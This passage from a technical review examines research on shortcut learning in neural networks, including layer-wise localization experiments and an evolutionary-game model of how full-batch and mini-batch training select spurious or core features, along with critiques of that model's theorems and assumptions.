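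The Boolean experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers could see which inputs each neuron used. In Qiu and colleagues' networks, almost all neurons that first learned the shortcut continued to encode it, while others gradually learned the core feature. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, neurons with a strong XOR signal had weak shortcut weights and vice versa, and a larger conflict set produced a larger signal subnetwork. But the features in these tasks occupy different parts of the input, which makes it easy for neurons to specialise, whereas colour and shape in Coloured MNIST come from the same pixels. Qiu and colleagues also found little overlap between the subnetworks on image data, though they used a method similar to Li and colleagues' probe. They say it would be hard to prove that the subnetworks remain separate throughout training.

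Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage from a shortcut depended on each part of a network. They divided four kinds of image network into six blocks each and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the rest on clean data, where the shortcut was uninformative. They trained the blocks at the same time, so each could adapt to the others, and then compared test errors.

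The table gives results for a pretrained ResNet-18. The shortcuts were a small digit blended into the corner of CIFAR-10 images, the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. The last three columns show how much of the extra error disappeared when only the part of the network named in that column was trained on clean data.

| Dataset | Test error, all clean | Test error, all with shortcut | Last layer clean | First four blocks clean | All but the last layer clean |
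|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 25.3% | 76% | 85% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 67% | 65% | 100% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 80% | 30% | 94% |

Training only the last layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the damage across all four architectures, which is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining. But training only the *other* layers on clean data removed nearly all of it, even though the last layer still trained on data with the shortcut. A shortcut seems to need both earlier layers that represent it and a last layer that uses it. Which layers represent it depends on the shortcut, with the corner digit mostly in the first four blocks and gender largely in the fifth.

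No single block caused the whole effect. On CIFAR-10, keeping each ResNet-18 block clean in turn reduced the error by amounts that added up to 144% of the extra error, so the blocks' contributions overlap.

These results rule out a shortcut that sits in only one layer, but the shortcut subnetwork that Li and colleagues describe can run through every layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov also did not examine individual neurons. The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the shortcut and core subnetworks hardly affect each other. Even with a clean last layer, 12% to 33% of the extra error remained, which suggests that training with the shortcut also weakened the core features in earlier layers. This could happen without a direct connection between the subnetworks, because both contribute to the same output and the shortcut reduces the error from which the core subnetwork learns.

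## 2026: full-batch and mini-batch training as a game between samples

The experiments on batch size left it unclear whether random sampling itself can weaken a shortcut. Li and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that it can. They assume separate core and shortcut subnetworks and treat training as an evolutionary game in which each training example supports one of the two. In the long run, every example supports the shortcut under full-batch training and the core feature under mini-batch training.

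### Samples as players

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which strategies spread if they earn more than others. The players don't have to reason about anything, so the theory can also describe animals or, in this case, images. The game has five parts:

- The players are the N training examples.
- An example's strategy is its tangent feature ∇f(x), the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. This is the direction in which the example pulls the weights. The model allows only two directions, one that mainly trains the core subnetwork and one that mainly trains the shortcut subnetwork.
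- An example's payoff is the amount by which a training step reduces its loss.
- After each round, the strategy with the higher average payoff gains one example from the other.
- Each example then switches strategy at random with a small probability ε. Biologists would call this a mutation.

In a real network, an example's tangent feature depends on the current weights, so a switch means that training has changed the direction of that example's gradient. Li and colleagues assume that strategies with higher payoffs spread, rather than deriving this from gradient descent. In support, they cite evidence that gradients gradually align with the task.

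They attribute the mutations to noise in the data. A network that relies on colour has to memorise the images that colour misclassifies. If it fails to memorise one, that image may switch to the other strategy.

### The payoff matrix

Let w₁ be the cumulative training of the core subnetwork and w₂ that of the shortcut subnetwork, both in rescaled units. For an example with label 1 and squared loss, a small step that raises the output f by δ lowers the loss by about δ(1 − f), so the payoff is the change in output times the remaining error.

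For an example with the core strategy, each unit of training raises the output by 1 if it goes to the core subnetwork and lowers it by γ if it goes to the shortcut subnetwork. The output so far is therefore w₁ − γw₂, and the remaining error is 1 − w₁ + γw₂. For an example with the shortcut strategy, each unit raises the output by 1 if it goes to the shortcut subnetwork and by γ if it goes to the core subnetwork, so the remaining error is 1 − w₂ − γw₁.

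The interference coefficient γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much training one subnetwork affects examples that support the other. Training the shortcut harms core examples, while training the core feature helps shortcut examples.

The table shows the four payoffs, with numerical values for γ = 0.5, w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.4. Li and colleagues' simulations start from these weights, which represent a network that has learned some of the shortcut and almost none of the core feature.

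| Example's strategy | Step trains the core subnetwork | Step trains the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Core | a = 1 + γw₂ − w₁ = 1.18 | b = −γa = −0.59 |
| Shortcut | c = γd = 0.295 | d = 1 − w₂ − γw₁ = 0.59 |

If all examples use the same strategy, each earns 1.18 with the core strategy and 0.59 with the shortcut. Economists call the core strategy *payoff-dominant* because a > d. But in a population split evenly between the two, a core example earns (1.18 − 0.59)/2 = 0.295 on average and a shortcut example earns (0.295 + 0.59)/2 = 0.44. The shortcut is *risk-dominant*, meaning it earns more against an even mixture (c + d > a + b). *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys a large economic literature on games in which these two criteria conflict.

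With a core share of α, the average payoffs are

core: 1.77α − 0.59,  shortcut: 0.59 − 0.295α.

They are equal at α = 57%. Above this share the core strategy pays more and spreads, and below it the shortcut does.

### Averaging over all examples selects the shortcut

Without mutations, the population stays at whichever extreme it reaches first, all core or all shortcut. Mutations let it leave either one, so the question becomes where it spends most of its time. Economists call a state *stochastically stable* if the fraction of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as the mutation rate goes to zero.

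We can find this state by counting mutations. Suppose we train on full batches of 1,000 examples, so that every payoff is an average over the whole population. From the all-shortcut state, 572 examples have to switch by chance before selection favours the core strategy, while leaving the all-core state takes only 429 switches. The probability of k simultaneous mutations is roughly proportional to εᵏ, so escaping the all-shortcut state is less likely by a factor of about ε¹⁴³. As ε goes to zero, the population spends almost all its time in the all-shortcut state, wherever it started (Theorem 11 in Li and colleagues' paper).

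Multiplying out the condition for risk dominance shows exactly when the theorem's conclusion holds:

w₂ − w₁ < 2γ(1 − w₁ − w₂)/(1 − γ²).

In the worked state, the left side is 0.38 and the right side is 0.77. The condition fails if the shortcut is too far ahead, because the error on shortcut examples is then so small that further training can hardly reduce it, while the error on core examples can still fall a lot.

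The theorem as printed limits w₁ − w₂ instead of w₂ − w₁. This must be a slip, because the proof uses w₂ − w₁ and the printed version is false. For example, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 satisfy the printed condition, but the core strategy then has the higher payoff as soon as its share exceeds 41%, so full-batch training would select it.

The conflict between the two criteria also disappears when interference is low. With the weights of the worked state, the core strategy is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant once γ is below about 0.3. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that methods which separate the features more cleanly could help. They also interpret extra weight on hard examples as a way to raise the core share. For example, doubling the weight of core examples would raise their share from 45% to 62%, above the threshold.

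### Random batches select the core feature

In mini-batch training, each example's payoff depends only on the other examples in its batch. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 examples have the core strategy. With the full batch, their average payoff is −0.24 and the others' is 0.53, so the core strategy becomes less common.

If the examples are now divided at random into ten batches of 100, two batches might happen to contain only core examples and the other eight only shortcut examples. Each core example then earns 1.18 and each shortcut example 0.59, so the core strategy spreads even though only a fifth of the population has it.

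Such a division has a probability of only about 10⁻¹³² in the model, because the 200 core examples have the higher payoff only if they all fall into at most three of the ten batches. But this probability does not depend on ε, whereas mutations become rarer as ε goes to zero. Even the rarest division then occurs many times before the next few mutations, so only the number of mutations matters in the limit.

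Theorem 12 compares these numbers. Let B be the batch size. From the all-shortcut state, about

B(a − b)/(a − d)

mutations are enough, because lucky divisions can do the rest. In the worked state this is 3B, however large the training set. If the training set is large enough, the all-core state withstands at least that many mutations under *every* possible division, so it is harder to leave. The worked state requires N ≥ 6B. With 1,000 examples and batches of 100, 300 mutations are enough to leave the all-shortcut state, but leaving the all-core state takes more than 300. The population therefore spends almost all its time in the all-core state.

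The theorem also requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ 1 and a > d. The second condition holds whenever the shortcut subnetwork has had more training than the core one.

### The same two results in economics

Economists had found the same contrast three decades earlier. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a population in which ongoing mutations disturb the spread of successful strategies. In their model, each player's payoff is an average over all possible opponents, as in full-batch training, and the risk-dominant strategy wins in the long run.

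Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, instead paired players at random and compared the payoffs the two strategies actually earned. This time the players settled on the payoff-dominant strategy. The proof of Theorem 12 follows similar steps, although Li and colleagues cite only the 1993 paper.

The payoffs of the worked state show why pairing helps. If two players out of 1,000 switch to the core strategy and play against each other, both earn 1.18 while everyone else earns 0.59. If they play against the whole population instead, they earn about −0.59. In *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, Miękisz notes that two such mutants meet with probability 1/(n − 1) in a population of n, which is 1 in 999 here.

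Mini-batches of ordinary size are much closer to the first model than to the second. Two core examples in the same batch of 100 still each get a payoff of only about −0.55, since the other 98 examples determine most of the step. Robson and Vega-Redondo found that their population converges relatively fast, but that speed depends on needing only a few mutations, so their result gives no reason to expect fast convergence when hundreds of examples have to switch.

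### The assumptions behind the payoffs

The result for full-batch training depends on an assumption about interference that is hard to justify. With the core subnetwork's direction written first, a core example pulls the weights in the direction (1, −γ) and a shortcut example in the direction (γ, 1). These directions are at right angles, so a small step along one has no first-order effect on examples that follow the other. In ordinary gradient descent, the step is a weighted sum of these pulls. The payoffs b and c would then be zero, and the core strategy would pay more above a share of

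d/(a + d) = 0.59/1.77 = 33%.

Full-batch training would therefore select the core feature too.

Li and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that core examples change only the core subnetwork, and shortcut examples only the shortcut subnetwork. They argue that connections between the subnetworks hide the other effects at the current step. Yet they keep γ when calculating how each example responds to the step. Without this uneven treatment, risk dominance and payoff dominance would coincide, and the theory would predict no long-run difference between full-batch and mini-batch training.

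The model also treats an example that switches strategy as if it had always used the new one. In the worked state, if an example switched from core to shortcut, its error would immediately fall from 1.18 to 0.59, even though the network's weights had not changed.

Equal mutation rates are another strong assumption. Li and colleagues explain that an example mutates when the network fails to memorise its details. This should happen more often to shortcut examples, because the core feature already classifies every image correctly. Suppose shortcut examples mutate at a rate of 0.001 and core examples at a rate of 0.0001. With full-batch training on 1,000 examples, the two escape probabilities are roughly 0.001⁵⁷² and 0.0001⁴²⁹, both about 10⁻¹⁷¹⁶. If core examples mutated any less often, full-batch training would select the core feature.

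Finally, the model divides "effective" examples into batches rather than real ones. An example with twice the error has twice the effect on the weights, so it counts as two. In the worked state, core examples have twice the error of shortcut examples, so core examples that make up 40% of the real images have an effective share of 57%. But a data loader draws real images, so the chance that a batch of ten contains only core examples is about 1 in 9,500, compared with the 1 in 270 implied by the effective share. Li and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call it a reasonable approximation.

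### How long is the long run?

In both theorems, training time goes to infinity first, and then the mutation rate goes to zero. Real training has a finite number of steps, and any mutations occur at a nonzero rate.

If 1% of 1,000 examples mutate in each round, about ten switch by chance while selection moves only one, so mutation mostly determines the outcome. The population settles at a core share of about 45%, where the two forces balance, and neither strategy takes over. Batches of 100 would make no difference, because at this share practically every batch contains both strategies.

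If mutations are rare enough for selection to matter, the wait becomes too long. Li and colleagues' proof gives an upper bound on the settling time that grows like

ε⁻ⁿ log(1/ε),

where n is the number of mutations needed to leave the losing state. With batches of 128, the worked state allows n to be as high as 384. Even at a mutation rate of 1%, the bound is then above 10⁷⁶⁸ rounds, and each round is a full pass through the data. The true time could be far shorter than the bound, but a typical training run makes at most a few hundred passes.

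Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, pointed out that the economic models' predictions for a limited period depend on how fast the population converges. In large populations where anyone can meet anyone, history largely determines which strategy people play. For a neural network, the relevant history is that it usually learns the shortcut first. By this reasoning, mini-batch training could remain in the all-shortcut state throughout any practical training run.

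The order of the limits also matters. Miękisz fixed the mutation rate and increased the number of players. When only one player at a time could change strategy, the *risk-dominant* strategy won in large populations, even with random pairing, because the randomness in pairing averages out. When all players changed at once, the payoff-dominant strategy won. The selection rule in Li and colleagues' model moves one example per round, so it is closer to the first case. With a large training set and a fixed mutation rate, we might therefore expect the shortcut to win under mini-batch training too.

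*Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) studies when very small matching noise has a negligible effect, and distinguishes two senses of "negligible". In the first, the noise stops mattering as it shrinks with everything else held fixed. In the second, which is more demanding, the noise does not change the outcome in the limit of no mutations. Theorem 12 shows that batch noise is not negligible in the second sense. The first sense is more relevant to a real training run, and in that sense the noise from large batches may well be negligible.

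The network's weights also change while the population evolves. In Li and colleagues' equations for the weights, training without data noise approaches w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.4 when γ = 0.5. These weights sum to 1.6, but both theorems require the sum to stay at or below 1 throughout training. At that endpoint every example has zero error, so all the payoffs are zero and selection no longer changes the population. The theorems can therefore describe only part of such a run, not its long-run behavior.

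### Does a smaller batch help more?

In the experiments, shortcut bias changed gradually with batch size, but Theorem 12 predicts no gradual change. For 60,000 examples in the worked state, it gives the same final outcome for batches of 10, 100 and 10,000. Smaller batches might speed up the process, because fewer mutations are needed to leave the all-shortcut state, but the theorem concerns only the limit.

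One reason is the way the model averages payoffs. It first averages the payoffs of core examples within each batch, then averages the results over all batches that contain core examples, so a batch with one core example counts as much as a batch with 100. When every batch contains both strategies, this average is exactly the full-batch payoff, however unevenly the core examples are spread. Random sampling therefore affects selection only when some batch contains a single strategy. At a core share of 20%, the chance that a given batch of 100 has no core examples is about 1 in 5 billion.

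If every example counted equally instead, batch size would have a gradual effect. Each example counts toward the makeup of its own batch, so a core example's batch contains, on average, slightly more core examples than a typical batch. For a large training set, the expected payoffs in the worked state then give the following thresholds.

| Batch size | Core share above which the core strategy pays more |
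|---|---|
| Full batch | 57.1% |
| 128 | 56.9% |
| 10 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 42.9% |

This effect is in the right direction but tiny for ordinary batch sizes. Only very small batches would make the core strategy risk-dominant.

The experiment that Li and colleagues ran alongside the theorems also shows a modest difference. They trained one network with the full batch and another with batches of 128, on Coloured MNIST images with a little Gaussian noise added. Both networks fit all the training labels. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.10% with the full batch and 98.06% with batches of 128.

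Since a tenth of such test images belong to the conflict set, the full-batch network must have classified at least 71% of that set correctly, and the mini-batch network at least 81%. So the full-batch network mostly classified these images by the digit's shape, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which every example ends up supporting the shortcut. The gap between the two networks could come from either gradient noise or the extra updates that smaller batches involve.

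## 2026: the long-run weight gap between the two subnetworks

In the game between samples, data noise only causes random switching. Li and colleagues therefore add a second model, in which the core share α changes together with the cumulative training of the core subnetwork, w₁, and of the shortcut subnetwork, w₂. This model has a separate setting for each kind of noise. They measure shortcut bias by the weight gap w₂ − w₁ at the end of training, which is positive if the shortcut dominates.

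In the model, data noise can widen the gap and gradient noise can narrow it, as the paper's Theorem 13 states, but the theorem as printed gives the wrong conditions for each effect.

### The equations

Let a = 1 + γw₂ − w₁ be the remaining error on an example that supports the core feature, and d = 1 − w₂ − γw₁ the error on one that supports the shortcut. As in the payoff matrix, γ is the interference between the subnetworks. The weights then change according to

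dw₁ = [αa + (1 − α)γd] e^(−τt) dt,

dw₂ = [(1 − α)d − αγa] e^(−τt) dt,

and the core share according to

dα = b(α) dt + σ dW, with b(α) = [(1 + γ)α − γ]a − [1 − (1 − γ)α]d.

Here b(α) is the average payoff of the core strategy minus that of the shortcut strategy, and W is Brownian motion. Whenever α reaches 0 or 1, the model reflects it back into the permitted range.

Data noise enters through τ. Li and colleagues reason that a network increasingly memorises noise as training goes on, which dilutes the signal from the real features, so the factor e^(−τt) shrinks every weight update. Gradient noise enters through σ, which makes the core share fluctuate as the examples fall into different batches. They assume both terms rather than deriving τ from the amount of noise in the images or σ from the batch size.

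In the game, each example trains only its own subnetwork. In the weight equations, a core example also weakens the shortcut subnetwork, and a shortcut example also strengthens the core one, as in ordinary gradient descent. The equation for α still uses the game's payoffs, so it and the weight equations can favour different subnetworks. In the state w₁ = 0.02, w₂ = 0.4 with γ = 0.5, the weight gap starts to shrink once the core share exceeds one seventh (14%), but the core strategy spreads only when that share exceeds 57%. Between these two values, training favours the core subnetwork while examples keep switching to the shortcut.

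### Data noise as early stopping

If the core share is constant, a change of the time variable makes the effect of data noise clear. Define the effective time

s = (1 − e^(−τt))/τ.

Since ds = e^(−τt) dt, writing the weight equations in terms of s removes the noise factor. The weights therefore follow the same path with any amount of data noise. The noise only determines how far along the path they get, because s can never exceed 1/τ. With τ = 0.3, training effectively stops at s = 3.3, no matter how many more steps we run.

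The path itself is simple. In the derivative of a, the terms containing d cancel, and the reverse is true for d. Each error therefore shrinks independently of the other:

a = a₀ exp(−α(1 + γ²)s),

d = d₀ exp(−(1 − α)(1 + γ²)s).

Without data noise, both errors go to zero for any core share strictly between 0 and 1. The weights then end at

w₁ = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ²), w₂ = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²),

so the core subnetwork wins by 2γ/(1 + γ²). At any earlier point, the gap is

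w₂ − w₁ = [(1 + γ)a − (1 − γ)d − 2γ]/(1 + γ²).

The table shows where training ends for γ = 0.5 and a core share of 10%, starting from w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.4. (The gaps come from unrounded weights.)

| Data noise τ | Effective training time 1/τ | w₁ (core) | w₂ (shortcut) | Gap w₂ − w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | unlimited | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.54 | −0.39 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
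| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The core subnetwork catches up even though nine in ten examples support the shortcut. Those examples soon have almost no error, so they stop changing the weights. The remaining tenth still have large errors, so they keep training the core subnetwork and undo some of the shortcut's training. The shortcut weight peaks at 0.72, then falls to 0.40. The core subnetwork overtakes the shortcut at an effective time of about 4.6, so the shortcut stays ahead if τ is above 0.22.

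In this model, data noise thus stops training before the core subnetwork has caught up, but gives the shortcut no new advantage. If this is right, a network trained on noisy images should resemble one trained on clean images and stopped early, and its shortcut bias should never exceed the highest value reached during clean training.

The weight gap is an imperfect measure of that bias, though. The model's output for a core example with label 1 is w₁ − γw₂, which is 0.22 at τ = 0.3, so the network classifies the example correctly even though the gap is still positive. The size of the core subnetwork's final lead is also hard to interpret, because it comes entirely from interference. With γ = 0, both weights end at 1 and the gap is zero.

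### Evidence for an early lead

The early-stopping explanation needs the shortcut to be ahead at first and the core feature to catch up later. Li and colleagues build the first part into their starting point, but there is independent support for it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a network's predictions for landbirds on land, the largest group in Waterbirds. The part of the output due to the background settled much faster than the part due to the bird. The paper also proves, for a simplified model in the lazy regime, that the shortcut subnetwork initially learns faster if

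shortcut strength × (2r − 1) > core strength,

where r is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. At r = 90%, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature.

Evidence for the second part comes from Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, who solved the training of a linear classifier exactly in the limit of many input dimensions. Their data form two clusters, and the label follows one linear rule in both. Which cluster an example belongs to is the shortcut. If v is the squared distance of each cluster's centre from the origin, Δ the variance within clusters and η twice the learning rate, the classifier learns the shortcut over a time of about

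1/(η(v + Δ))

and the core rule over a time of about 1/(ηΔ), with time measured as the number of training examples divided by the number of dimensions. In their example, η is 0.5, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the two times are 0.12 and 20. With 1,000 dimensions, that means about 120 examples for the shortcut and 20,000 for the core rule. The shortcut alone classifies 90% of the examples correctly, yet the classifier eventually abandons it and aligns almost perfectly with the core rule. A run that stopped after 1,000 examples would leave it relying mostly on the shortcut.

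The crossing time in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* supports the same order of events in a non-linear network. In the paper's simulations, the shortcut weights also grew and then shrank when the conflict set was large enough, much as w₂ does here. Qiu and colleagues found less shrinkage, with the last-layer weights on the shortcut staying fairly stable after the core feature had emerged, especially when the shortcut was highly reliable. In both papers, as in the model, the shortcut never disappears completely.

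All three studies used fresh examples throughout training, so they support the claimed order of learning but not the claim that data noise interrupts it. The best theoretical support for the second claim is the linear model of Bayat and colleagues, in which the shortcut does lasting harm only if the classifier can memorise the exceptions. They prove this in the limit where the training set grows and weight decay approaches zero.

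This mechanism is more selective than the factor e^(−τt), which slows both subnetworks equally. The theorem also requires the shortcut's scale to be much larger than σₙ√(D/m), where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise, D the number of noise coordinates and m the number of examples that agree with the shortcut. With 3,000 coordinates, 900 such examples and σₙ = 1, the scale must be much larger than 1.8. Stronger noise raises this threshold, so the theorem doesn't show that reliance on the shortcut keeps growing with the noise.

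### The missing minus sign

The first half of Theorem 13 covers the case of a constant core share. If w₂ starts at or above (1 − γ)/(1 + γ²), the gap should never shrink as τ rises beyond a critical value τ_c. The worked example meets this condition, since w₂ starts at 0.4 and the threshold is also 0.4. Its critical value is about 2.47, but the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.38 as τ rises above it.

The error is in a derivative. At the end of training, the gap has the form

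constant + A₁e^(λ₁/τ) + A₂e^(λ₂/τ),

with A₁ = −0.236, λ₁ = −1.125, A₂ = 1.416 and λ₂ = −0.125 in the example. The derivative of e^(λ/τ) with respect to τ is −(λ/τ²)e^(λ/τ), so the derivative of the gap is

−N(τ)/τ², where N(τ) = A₁λ₁e^(λ₁/τ) + A₂λ₂e^(λ₂/τ).

The derivative has the opposite sign to N, but Li and colleagues' proof leaves out the minus sign and gives them the same sign. In the example, N is negative below τ_c = 2.47 and positive above it, so the gap rises until τ reaches τ_c and then falls.

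A drop of 0.02 hardly matters, but the error becomes important when few examples support the core feature. The next table gives the final gap for other core shares, with the same γ and starting weights.

| Core share α | τ → 0 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.8 | τ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 10% | −0.80 | −0.39 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 20% | −0.80 | −0.68 | −0.19 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
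| 50% | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.26 | 0.38 |

For core shares between one seventh and one half, more data noise always widens the gap, as Li and colleagues intended to show. Below one seventh, the gap first widens and then narrows. Above one half, the printed claim is correct only because the proof also has the wrong sign for N in that range, and the two errors cancel.

If no example supports the core feature, data noise only narrows the gap. The core subnetwork can't catch up, so cutting training short only limits the shortcut's lead. This is awkward for the theory as a whole, because Theorem 11 predicts a core share of zero for full-batch training in the long run, and in that state data noise would reduce reliance on the shortcut.

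### How gradient noise raises the core share

The second half of the theorem concerns σ. Its proof holds the weights fixed and works out how often the core share takes each value in the long run. The probability density is proportional to

exp(2G(α)/σ²), where G(α) is the integral of b from 0 to α.

In the starting state, b(α) = 2.065α − 1.18, so G(α) = 1.0325α² − 1.18α. G is 0 at α = 0, falls to its minimum at the 57% threshold and rises again to −0.15 at α = 1. The core share therefore spends most of its time near the two ends. When the noise is weak, the small difference in G between the ends keeps the share close to zero almost all the time. Stronger noise flattens the density and moves the average towards one half. Reflection is essential to this shift, because a share at zero can only go up.

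The proof therefore needs G(1) to be negative, which is equivalent to

(1 + γ)d > (1 − γ)a.

This is also the condition for the shortcut to be risk-dominant in the game. The theorem as printed reverses the inequality. In the starting state, the left side is 0.89 and the right side is 0.59, so the proof's condition holds and the printed one fails.

When the printed condition holds, gradient noise has the opposite effect. The condition holds, for example, at the weights where training ended for τ = 0.8 in the first table. Shortcut examples there have an error of 0.14, against 1.01 for core examples, so the two sides of the inequality are 0.22 and 0.50. The table compares the long-run average core share in the two states.

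| Gradient noise σ | Starting state | Later state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 24% | 73% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 53% |
| → ∞ | 50% | 50% |

Gradient noise weakens whichever strategy has the advantage, so it doesn't inherently favour the core feature. In the later state, the core strategy already has the advantage, and the noise only weakens it.

A single training run can pass from the first situation to the second. With a core share of 10%, the proof's condition holds only up to an effective time of 0.41. A run with τ = 0.3 continues to 3.3, so the theorem covers about the first eighth of it. The proof also assumes the weights have the same distribution when it compares different values of σ, although the weights would train differently with a different core share.

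These long-run averages may take far too long to reach. With the weights fixed at the starting state, the typical time for noise to raise the core share from zero to the 57% threshold grows roughly like exp(0.67/σ²) as σ falls. This factor is about 70 at σ = 0.4 and 10²⁹ at σ = 0.1. If the noise is weak, a share that starts near zero would therefore stay there even after the weights have begun to favour the core strategy. Moderate noise could move it away from zero, while very strong noise would keep it near one half.

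Li and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. They started from w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 0.4, with τ set to 0.3. With σ = 0.1, the core share quickly approached zero and the shortcut subnetwork continued to grow. With σ = 0.4, the core strategy gradually took over, and the network eventually began to unlearn the shortcut. When they raised τ to 0.8 and kept σ at 0.4, the shortcut subnetwork stayed ahead. If γ is 0.5, any constant core share between about 14% and 30% would give the same two outcomes, and this range includes the 24% in the table. Over a wider range of settings, the average gap grew with τ and shrank with σ.

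The simulations use the same equations as the theorem, so they can't test its assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that σ is constant. If a fraction α of the examples support the core feature, the fraction in a random batch of size B has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/B). For a batch of 128, this is 2.7 percentage points when α is 10%, but zero when α is zero, because there are no core examples to sample. Real sampling noise therefore disappears at the boundary, where the model depends on it most. Another source of randomness, such as the mutations in the game, would have to introduce the first core examples.

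In the model, gradient noise also has no lasting effect unless data noise or limited training time cuts training short. In the earlier table, the gap approaches −0.80 as τ goes to zero for every core share above zero. On clean data, a smaller batch should help the core subnetwork catch up sooner, but it shouldn't change the gap at the end of a long enough run, provided some examples keep supporting the core feature. Barsbey and colleagues trained their networks until they fit every label and still found large differences between learning rates, though a network can also fit every label by memorising.

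### Input noise and batch size on Coloured MNIST

Li and colleagues varied both kinds of noise in a real network trained on Coloured MNIST. With clean images, the network's predictions followed colour early in training and mostly followed the digit's shape later. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the images increased the shortcut bias. When the researchers repeated the training with several noise levels and batch sizes, more input noise raised the bias and smaller batches lowered it.

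The model predicts this pattern, but a low bias also rises when a network merely gets worse at recognising digits. To check for this, Li and colleagues tracked errors on the images where colour and shape agree.

Their formula for the bias contains another error. The text defines bias as one minus accuracy on the conflict set, but the formula in the appendix gives the accuracy itself. The definition in the text must be the intended one, because the appendix formula would reverse every result.

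The comparison of full-batch training with batches of 128 used weaker input noise, at a level of 0.1. Li and colleagues projected each image's tangent feature onto two dimensions. After full-batch training, the images still separated clearly by colour, while the two digit classes overlapped. After mini-batch training, the digit classes separated well and the colours overlapped. These projections show which differences between images most influenced the gradients, but not which feature decided the predictions.

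Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.10% with the full batch and 98.06% with batches of 128. If the test set had MNIST's usual 10,000 images, that is 290 errors versus 194, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of test images. The paper doesn't report how many random seeds it used, so the difference could still be due to chance variation between training runs.

The paper gives no learning rates or epoch counts, and it doesn't match the number of updates across batch sizes. The mini-batch network may therefore have relied less on colour only because it trained for more steps, which the early-stopping explanation would also predict. The experiments use one dataset with a single shortcut, the colour shared by all of a digit's pixels. Input noise might more easily hide a shortcut confined to a small patch.

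The experiments also omit label noise, although the model treats all data noise alike. Randomly flipping labels reduces the extra memorisation that the shortcut requires, which changes the solution that training heads towards. The factor e^(−τt) can't represent this, because it changes only how far training gets. Recording accuracy on the conflict set and on the other images throughout training would help distinguish the two effects. If noise only stops training early, the noisy runs should pass through the same pairs of accuracies as a clean run, but end at an earlier pair.
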